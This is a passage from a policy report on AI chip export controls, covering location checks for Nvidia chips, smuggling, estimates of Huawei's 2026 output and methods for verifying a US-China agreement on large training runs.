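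Radio signals can beat the limit for fibre because they travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A chip 1,500 km away could answer over a chain of radio links in 10 milliseconds and appear to be within 1,000 km. Using the higher speed in the landmark's formula guards against this but makes all its circles 50% wider.

An attacker could also take over a landmark, or extract a chip's secret key and copy it to a small computer in the permitted country. Key extraction is probably the greater worry if the attacker is a state with good laboratories, because the rest of the method assumes that only the real chip can sign.

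False alarms could be a bigger everyday problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists their frequency among the open questions, along with regional accuracy and whether the method can handle millions of chips. If a daily check of a million chips wrongly flagged one in a thousand, officials would have 1,000 cases to investigate every day.

### What the checks would miss

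A chip can respond to a location check only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. It cannot respond from a ship or a warehouse, where a smuggler may have the best chance to take it. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong would not respond, for example. Large cloud companies also leave some chips switched off, and some data centres have no internet connection, so a failure to respond does not by itself show that a chip is missing.

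A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A server in Johor can pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it. The US licence rule of November 2026 deals with this separately, for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

Audits could fill some of these gaps, but smugglers have found ways to deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace those already sent to China. One defendant also allegedly posed as a law firm assistant during an inspection. Rehman criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

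Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at random to send particular chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose a company has secretly sold a share *d* of its chips. The chance that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 22 requests give a 90% chance of detecting it, but if only one in a hundred is missing, the same chance takes about 230 requests. Companies could probably handle these requests, since data centres already replace faulty chips, but embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining methods, with signal-based checks running continuously and inspectors following up on anything suspicious.

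### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

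In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could determine which country a chip was in. TechInformed explained that customers would choose whether to install it. According to The Decoder, the software estimates location from delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia calls the product Fleet Intelligence and markets it mainly as a tool for monitoring large numbers of chips.

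On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The industry's claim that location checks are infeasible is hard to maintain when its largest company requires them of customers.

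Running the checks worldwide would still be a much bigger task. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 chips is a sixth of the reported Hong Kong stockpile. The company has not said when the rule starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed reports behind the tool only on its Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The tool would not cover the older H200, the best chip Nvidia is allowed to sell to China. The technology site Tech Times, which Voltgrid News cites, also warned that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

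Cost is a weaker objection. According to an estimate in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, updating the firmware would cost less than $1 million, and a network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Each landmark would therefore cost $25,000 a year, slightly less than the price of one H200. CSIS criticised the original six-month deadline because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. The June 2026 text partly addresses this criticism because it allows a year and does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip.

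The security objection is harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that because Nvidia sells the same chips to American companies and government agencies, a flaw in the checking software could expose their locations too. Supporters reply that the software would only extend functions the chips already have and could not read the owner's data. This should limit the damage from a flaw, but only if engineers keep the location check separate from the chip's other software.

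### Whether tracking drives buyers away

CSIS presents the fullest commercial case against the bill. It warns that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may turn to suppliers that seem free of American oversight. It compares this with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because they worried about US control through the software. CSIS also sees the H20 affair as an early example of this backlash.

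Supporters answer that the bill targets smuggling through third countries, so Beijing's approval matters little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It argues that if Washington cannot track chips, it must either tolerate smuggling or restrict whole regions, and that broad restrictions also push buyers towards China. Under the June text, Commerce could recommend easier exports for chips with security mechanisms but would not have to grant them.

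China's behaviour gives the first argument only limited support. Officials reportedly eased the limits on H200s in July 2026, four months after the unanimous committee vote and in the same month that Beijing denounced the chip measures. If fear of tracking had driven the restrictions, they should have tightened as the bill advanced. Officials' later interest in the RTX Pro 5500 is less informative, because the bill would probably not cover that card. Beijing then kept most of the H200s in Hong Kong as the bill neared passage. Fear of tracking could explain that decision, but no public evidence confirms it.

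Nvidia would lose little if Beijing refused tracked chips altogether, since licensed sales to China had recently added only about 2% to its expected revenue. A refusal would do more harm to anyone trying to monitor AI development, because Chinese companies would do more of their work on Huawei chips, and the bill could not force Huawei to add location checks.

The bill is also an awkward fit for licensed sales to China. An H200 that ByteDance buys legally would need a security mechanism like any other exported chip. But a location check could only confirm that the chip was in China, where it was supposed to be, and Chinese officials would probably not welcome American auditors. Commerce could reduce the friction without weakening the fight against smuggling, because the bill lets it set different requirements for different regions.

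Buyers outside China are a better test, since the checks are mainly for them. The clearest reaction comes from Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he also said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

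Nvidia has made similar demands in Southeast Asia, where cloud providers must join its monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It has also told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. In *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes one response, "It will definitely hurt business", which was a complaint about losing Chinese customers rather than about reporting where the chips are.

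Gulf buyers do not appear to have objected publicly to location checks, but this is weak evidence that Gulf governments are content, because a buyer waiting for American approval has good reason to keep quiet. In the week the House bill appeared, President Trump was touring the region and announcing deals to send it AI chips. Gulf buyers have also accepted stricter conditions before. G42 in the United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed to remove its Huawei equipment.

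These buyers also have few alternatives. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, but none of these countries has a supplier that could replace Nvidia at scale. The same law would cover AMD's chips, and Huawei can barely meet demand in China. American chipmakers are therefore unlikely to lose many customers over location checks in the next year or two. The risk will grow if Huawei starts to export chips in large numbers.

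Under the June text, Commerce would have to assess foreign chips every year. It could waive the chip security requirements if they harmed American competitiveness and national security and other export-control powers had not solved the problem, but only once a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips without the required mechanisms was available. By then, some customers might already have built data centres around Huawei's hardware and software, and waiving the requirements would not quickly bring them back.

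Buyers may also worry about what Congress will require next. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, which the system would verify before the chip could connect. If a Malaysian data centre failed a location check under the present bill, it would face questions from Nvidia or the Commerce Department, but its chips would keep running. Under Foster's next bill, the data centre could lose the use of its chips. A government that had accepted location checks could reasonably refuse to import chips that need a licence to run.

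## Counting the world's AI chips as supply chains separate

No government publishes a list of the world's AI chips, and American location checks would not cover Huawei's, so anyone who wants to know how much computing power exists and who holds it has to estimate. The estimates are fairly good for large American companies and much worse for China. Chinese restrictions on Nvidia and US export controls are removing some of the evidence used to make these estimates.

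### Accounts, electricity and customs records

Estimates of the number of AI chips usually start from company accounts. Nvidia reports its data centre revenue every quarter, and dividing that by average prices gives a rough number of chips. To estimate who bought them, Epoch AI, a research group that maintains public databases on AI hardware, starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of this revenue. It divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia during an AI building boom. Epoch thought this unlikely, so it raised Meta's share to about 13%.

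Epoch AI calculated that these five companies owned 71% of the computing power in the database at the end of 2025. Most of the known total therefore belongs to companies that must publish accounts.

Electricity offers another route. Epoch estimates the holdings of Elon Musk's xAI from the working capacity of its data centres. Satellite images help here, because analysts can count cooling units and see when a building is finished. The conversion is simple:

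number of chips = power available to servers / power per server × chips per server

A server with eight Nvidia B300s draws up to 15.1 kilowatts, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so 100 megawatts could run about 53,000 B300s. But an analyst has to know which chips a data centre uses to make this kind of estimate. Huawei's CloudMatrix gets about 2.5 times less computing power from each watt than Nvidia's best Blackwell servers, so two data centres that look the same in satellite images and use the same amount of electricity could have very different computing power. Ansari also notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

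Customs data are of limited help in counting AI chips. Trade statistics group AI accelerators with other computer equipment and record their value but not their speed, and smugglers falsify customs forms. Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese data centres do not cross a border, so they leave no customs record.

Cloud companies' billing records are more detailed. Ansari describes a proposal for these companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a customer could avoid the warning by splitting its work among several providers, and billing records don't cover work that a company runs on its own chips.

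### A registry from factory to data centre

A chip registry would replace much of this guesswork with a ledger. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed an international one in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A full version would work roughly like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a unique number, ideally tied to a secret key inside the chip, and reports it.
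2. The chip's designer reports which server maker or customer received it.
3. At every later sale, both buyer and seller report the transfer, so that the two entries have to match.
4. The final owner declares which data centre the chip is in.
5. Inspectors compare a sample of chips with their entries, and owners report any they scrap.

The registry could then find missing chips by subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips scrapped

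Any count of the world's AI chips depends on an accurate figure for how many have been made. That figure can be obtained for American designs because TSMC manufactures nearly all of them and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they need. A few firms, all in countries friendly to the United States, could provide a complete starting list of these chips.

Because Huawei has a separate supply chain, the subtraction doesn't work for the world as a whole, though it would still work for Nvidia's chips. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate the market is ending, and that the technical work needed to take advantage of it could take about as long as the period lasts. Anyone starting a registry in 2027 would also have to find the millions of chips sold before then.

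### How much Huawei will make in 2026

The most quoted comparison of American and Chinese AI chip output is in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which estimated that American companies would produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much. A B300-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia B300, measured by TPP (peak speed times bit length).

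IFP based the American figure on company accounts. Nvidia's revenue and average prices implied that it made 2.31 million B300-equivalents in 2025. IFP then assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, which would require making another 4.34 million. Nvidia was using 63% of TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that almost all American AI chips need, so IFP divided the 4.34 million by 0.63 to include Nvidia's American rivals.

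Huawei publishes annual accounts but does not break out its AI chips, so outsiders mostly estimate production from inputs such as wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and modelled a scenario in which Huawei's Ascends used at most 20,000 of them. A wafer fits about 80 Ascend 910C dies, and each 910C needs two. If every die worked, 20,000 wafers a month would produce 9.6 million chips a year. But the reports that IFP cites put the share of usable Ascends between 5% and 20%, so even if the wafer count is right, annual output could be anywhere from 480,000 to 1.9 million chips.

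The two ends of IFP's range come from forecasts by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall from 146,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 to 62,000 in 2026 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000. To account for other Chinese chipmakers, IFP added an amount equal to half of Huawei's output, based on one firm's assessment for 2025.

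Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. By IFP's conversion, that is about 232,000 B300-equivalents, well above the top of IFP's range. Epoch based its estimate on how many Ascend chips Huawei could equip with memory from its Korean-made stockpile, from smuggling and from Chinese factories, allowing for a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip.

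Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from one chip, the Ascend 950PR. Epoch expects half of the 1.5 million chips to be 950PRs. These account for about 100,000 B300-equivalents, and without them Epoch's total would be about 132,000, within IFP's range. The 950PRs seem to use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, so an analyst who tracked only high-bandwidth memory, the obvious bottleneck in 2025, would have missed them.

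Revenue figures do not establish how many chips Huawei sells, because the number depends on the price. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That would equal sales of 1.5 million chips at $8,000 each, but only 600,000 at $20,000, Epoch's guess at the price of the more powerful 950DT.

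Estimates of Nvidia's output differ by more in absolute terms than estimates of Huawei's. Epoch's figure for Nvidia in 2026 works out at about 6.1 million B300-equivalents and IFP's is 4.34 million, a difference several times larger than Huawei's total output. Nvidia's accounts will largely resolve that disagreement within months, but Huawei may never publish anything comparable.

### The training run inside the margin of error

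IFP's range for Huawei spans 98,000 B300-equivalents, about 1.4% of expected American production. That uncertainty hardly affects comparisons of countries' computing power, but it matters a good deal for verifying that nobody is secretly training a very large model.

Take the same run of 10^27 operations that served to size the Hong Kong stockpile. IFP's figures for an eight-chip server give the B300 a peak speed of 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and so about 2.25 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation:

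10^27 / (98,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 11.3 million seconds, or about 131 days

This is right for 98,000 actual B300s, but the disputed chips are Ascends. A B300's high TPP comes from its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, which most developers were not yet using for training when IFP wrote. An Ascend 910C reaches its full TPP with 16-bit numbers. About 4.8 of them match a B300's TPP of 60,000, and together they perform 3.75 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. With that speed in the formula, the disputed Ascends would finish the run in about 79 days. At 30% utilisation, the rate Huawei's researchers reported, they would need 105 days.

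| Amount of Huawei hardware | B300-equivalents | Time for 10^27 operations at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's low estimate for 2026 | 62,000 | About 124 days |
| Difference between IFP's low and high estimates | 98,000 | About 79 days |
| IFP's high estimate | 160,000 | About 48 days |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 232,000 | About 33 days |

These times assume that one developer has all the chips in one well-connected cluster from the first day. In reality, Huawei delivers them over a year to competing customers, who use many of them for inference. The 98,000 figure is the difference between forecasts, not a count of hidden chips. Even so, a government relying on such estimates could not rule out a run of this size by showing that all known chips were busy.

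Comparisons of countries' computing power depend on the unit used. In October 2025, IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Its December report on Hopper chips gave a range of 21 to 49 times, depending on whether one counts the Blackwell chips' 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

### Records that disappear with the imports

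When Nvidia legally sells a chip to China, several American organisations learn about it. Nvidia records the revenue, and its disclosures about China are Epoch's main evidence for how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies own. For a licensed H200, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If Beijing refuses the chip, BIS receives no such list for any Chinese data centre.

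The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong equal about 158,000 B300-equivalents, almost exactly IFP's high estimate of Huawei's output. If the companies that wanted them use Huawei's Ascend chips instead, American officials will have to estimate the number of chips from data on wafers and memory rather than read it in licence files.

Those files list expected users but contain little information about what anyone does with the chips, and much of what they contain comes from the buyer. Washington had itself cut off most of the better records by banning sales of Nvidia's best chips to China from 2022.

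Smuggled chips are harder to count than licensed imports or Ascends. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, cites an estimate by Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The range spans about 346,000 B300-equivalents, three and a half times the gap between the estimates for Huawei, though it covers several years of smuggling and the Huawei estimates cover one year of production. If Beijing's port inspections reduce smuggling, they could therefore make China's computing power somewhat easier to estimate.

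### Rented chips and the American rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which lets foreign businesses observe some of their computing. A Malaysian operator that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese developer knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and can often guess whether the customer is training a model. The American government does not automatically receive this information, but it can ask for it, and an operator that wants more Nvidia chips has reason to answer.

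Outsiders can see less when the Chinese company owns the data centre, because the operator that holds the records may itself be Chinese. Feith told the committee that a gap in American rules had apparently let Chinese firms' subsidiaries in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere buy servers full of Blackwell chips, until BIS stated on May 31, 2026 that such sales needed a licence. A shell company between the operator and the real customer also limits what outsiders can see.

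American export law largely did not cover renting computing power until a new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

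"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to 200 B300s or about 760 H200s. By the training formula, 200 B300s would need about 21 months to reach even 10^25 operations, so the rule covers ordinary commercial use as well as the training of large models.

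The duty also applies when an existing data centre takes on Chinese customers. Operators that already served them above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the transaction. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, with penalties that include import restrictions.

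The rule may help with counting chips, depending on how BIS uses it. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must now investigate who owns their customers. If BIS grants a fair number of licences, the applications will give it new information about Chinese use of rented chips. BIS promises to decide case by case, but it also says the rule should undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, which suggests it will refuse many requests for large clusters.

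Customers who were refused could rent small amounts from many unconnected operators, which might be enough for inference but would work poorly for training a large model. They could also move the work to China, where no foreign operator would see it. In early December 2026 it was too soon to know how many licences BIS would grant.

### Whether Chinese factories would be easier to audit

Chips from a separate Chinese supply chain might not be harder to count if China were willing to give auditors access to its production records. Imported and smuggled chips pass through hundreds of traders and end up in data centres all over the country, whereas advanced Chinese chips come from far fewer sites. SMIC dominates processor production, and Epoch assumes that CXMT makes about ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as XMC, the next Chinese supplier. Auditors could compare the wafers entering these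 plants with the working chips leaving them, so they would no longer have to guess the yield.

Even a rough audit would improve on present knowledge. If Huawei's true output were 160,000 B300-equivalents and inspectors could establish it to within 10% either way, the remaining range would be 32,000, a third of the present gap between IFP's estimates. The chips still in doubt would take about eight months to complete the run of 10^27 operations.

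Production may be less concentrated than this suggests. Feith refers to dozens of factories that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei, and SemiAnalysis says Huawei is building its own factories. Epoch expects several more Chinese companies to produce high-bandwidth memory in meaningful amounts by 2030. Auditors would have to visit each new site, and they might not know about some of them.

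Factory audits in China would also miss Chinese chips made elsewhere. IFP reported in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. Accurate audits of SMIC and CXMT that year could still have missed a large share of the Ascend chips that Huawei sold. The problem should shrink as Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign components, which Epoch expects to happen in 2026, but smuggled memory could prolong it.

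Beijing has given no sign that it would agree to such an audit. It has a strong reason to refuse, because Washington could use accurate figures for yield and memory supply to see which of its export controls were working and what to restrict next. China would probably want some assurance about those controls before it let foreigners count its chips. The two sides would need to negotiate a treaty covering how inspectors might check the factories and what each side could demand in return.

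## Verifying an international AI agreement across rival chips

Suppose the United States and China agreed to give each other 30 days' notice before training any model with more than 10^27 operations. Each government would want to know whether the other was secretly training a model above that limit. Researchers have worked out several ways to check, mostly while American companies dominated the market for advanced AI chips. If Chinese data centres run on Huawei's Ascends, American inspectors will have to judge evidence from Chinese-designed chips. Chinese inspectors would face the same problem with Nvidia's chips in the United States.

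### What each side would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the owner described it?
- Does that work comply with the rule?
- Did the declared data centres also do undeclared work?
- Are there large data centres that nobody declared?

Inspectors can easily check compliance with a notice rule, because they only have to compare the size of a run with the threshold. Undeclared work is harder to detect, because a government that wanted to cheat would send no notice. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

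Inspectors worry that a chip or meter will give false readings that protect its owner. The owner worries that the inspectors' equipment will copy its models or disable its data centre, a fear similar to the one the CAC expressed about the H20. Neither side can easily reassure the other, because it is hard to prove that a device has no hidden function.

Inspectors will never account for every hour of every chip, so the parties would have to decide how much unexplained work to tolerate. The formula for training time shows what a given margin allows:

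time for a hidden run = threshold / (declared chips × unexplained share × peak speed × utilisation)

Suppose China declares a million Ascend 910Cs and inspectors cannot account for 5% of their computation, the equivalent of 50,000 chips. At 30% utilisation, those chips would take about 2.7 years to reach a threshold of 10^27 operations, which is probably too slow to be worth hiding. If the threshold were 10^26, they would need only 99 days.

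The same margin would favour the United States. If the 6.89 million B300-equivalents forecast for American companies in 2026 were all B300s in American data centres running at 40% utilisation, 5% of them could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 37 days. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to insist on an absolute limit, such as a maximum number of unexplained chip-hours.

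### A security processor around each chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the checks into the hardware. Under the notice rule, their design would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure that detects tampering, along with a small security chip called a guarantee processor.
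2. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which records how much computing goes into each model.
3. The guarantee processors in a cluster identify one another by digital signatures and combine their records.
4. The cluster issues a signed statement that no model trained there has passed 10^27 operations. The statement does not have to reveal the exact total or anything about the model.
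5. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, it erases the chip's secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign statements. Some versions would also destroy the AI chip.

The parties could use the guarantee processor only for reporting. They could also program it to stop computation at the threshold unless notice has been given, or to block the chip if its owner does not install regular updates. That would amount to a disclosed kill switch, though a group of states could control it instead of one supplier.

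Both governments would have to trust the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories that make them. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open to inspection. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rivals could vet an existing design, develop a new one together, or each build their own version of the critical parts. If each built its own, everything leaving the AI chip would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. It could also have two enclosures, one inside the other. In the paper's example, this raises the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

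This duplicated design suits a world with separate chip industries, because neither side has to trust the other's processor. Both sides would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. A faulty or malicious processor could also lock the device by producing a mismatched output, so China might fear that an American component could shut down its data centres.

Inspectors would also test finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in a thousand, chosen at random. If a factory has secretly altered *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

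probability of detection = 1 − 0.999^*n*

For 1,000 altered devices this is 63%, and for 10,000 it is over 99.99%. A run of 10^27 operations needs many thousands of chips, so sampling suits the notice rule well, as long as the tests can recognise an altered device. Sampling would do little to prevent the theft of a model, because that might take only one altered device.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious, noting that nobody has published how much a chip would slow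 down if all its data passed through another processor. The designers also acknowledge that the system could govern only the most advanced AI, and that software is much easier to check mathematically than a physical enclosure.

A guarantee processor has to interpret the instructions of the chip it guards, so one programmed for Nvidia's chips could not interpret those of Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia and Huawei would both have to disclose sensitive details about their chips, but they could probably use the same basic processor and enclosure. The processor is also much simpler than an AI accelerator, so Chinese factories could make it with their older machines.

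### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose that governments rely on six largely independent layers of evidence rather than a single technology. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it could reveal an unannounced run | Does it depend on the other side's AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of the work they did | Yes, entirely |
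| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Partly, because they must interpret each maker's data |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show more work than the owner declared | Only for reference figures on speed and power |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a violation | No |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | No |
| National intelligence | Agencies find people, messages or files that reveal the run | No |

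Owners first confidentially declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors then collect evidence from the layers and look for discrepancies, such as a declared job that took much longer than it should have. If they find one, they might first ask for an explanation, then demand a closer inspection and eventually a temporary halt at the data centre.

Separate hardware causes the most problems for the layer that uses the chips' own security features. That layer relies on signed firmware, so Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the chipmaker's keys and letting the inspectors decide which firmware to approve. Huawei has announced its own version of Nvidia's protected computing, so its Ascend chips may have some of the necessary features. But American inspectors would still rely on hardware that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made.

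Even chips from a friendly supplier may not be secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. They calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid some of this trouble because engineers can design them separately from the AI chip. But tapping the links between individual chips would mean redesigning each company's proprietary hardware, such as Nvidia's NVLink and Huawei's equivalent. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less of the traffic. Even there, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to either keep only samples or analyse the data immediately.

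To interpret readings from physical sensors, inspectors need an accurate figure for each chip's performance. If Huawei understated an Ascend's speed, the owner could run extra computation that the power readings would not reveal. Inspectors could test chips themselves or take some apart and study the circuits under a microscope. This should be manageable for chips on public sale, but harder for chips that a government keeps for its own use.

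The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. A large secret run would involve many staff. For example, OpenAI credited 287 of its people for GPT-4, its 2023 model. If a government also altered chips to hide the run, chip designers and factory engineers would know about it too. However, a government could choose a small, loyal group and watch it closely. AI that does more of the engineering would also reduce the number of people who know. Formal whistleblower programmes would need protection from the government whose secrets staff were reporting. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspected parties will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

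### Re-running samples in a trusted data centre

Scher and Thiergart include another approach, in which inspectors repeat part of a developer's work and see whether they get the same result. Baker and colleagues describe the steps in more detail, and for the notice rule they would look roughly like this:

1. The developer records the code and data for each job, and saves copies of the model at intervals during training.
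2. Inspectors choose some of those intervals at random.
3. The developer sends the material to a data centre that both sides consider secure.
4. Computers there start from one saved copy, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results.
5. Inspectors add up the chip-hours they have confirmed. The hours left over must be too few for a run above the threshold.

The developer's government would guard the building, search people as they left and block radio signals. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers inside. Ideally, only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would leave the building.

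A developer could try to disguise a run of 10^27 operations as ten runs of 10^26, each continuing from the last. Inspectors would therefore have to check the weights each run started from. If a developer said a run had started from random weights, inspectors could generate those weights again and repeat the first training steps to check.

Rival chips make verification harder because computers round off numbers. For example, a chip that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips may add numbers in different orders, so an honest training run on Huawei's Ascend chips might not exactly match a repeat on Nvidia chips. If inspectors allow for small differences,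 a cheat could exploit that allowance.

The developer could convert its code to run on chips the inspectors trust, but this takes a lot of work and the results would still match only approximately. Imitating the original chip in software would be more precise, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that it might take about 10,000 times as much computing. It would be more practical to put Ascends in the trusted data centre, monitor them closely and check some of their results on other chips. American participants would probably need their government's permission, because its guidance expressly tolerates only the testing of Ascends.

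Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They say that most of the methods in their survey need years of research, but that inspectors with better physical access could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might fabricate convincing records of training that never took place, and researchers do not yet know which tests would rule this out.

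### Checks that work on any chip

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that depend on special hardware from those that need only a country's own intelligence or access to a site. Site access matters more when each side uses its own chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include checks built into chips.

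Inspectors can count Huawei's Ascend chips as easily as Nvidia's, and cameras can record whether anyone removes them. Scher and Thiergart think both measures could begin immediately if governments allowed them. The biggest exception would probably be military data centres, which neither government would readily open to the other. The parties could also use signal-based location checks, but only on chips whose secret keys both sides consider secure.

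Monitoring a data centre's outside connections does not depend on which chips it uses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes routing all traffic through a gateway that removes places where someone could hide a message. The gateway sends inspectors short digital fingerprints of the data. Inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and ask the owner for the matching data, to be checked in a protected facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much data the site handles.

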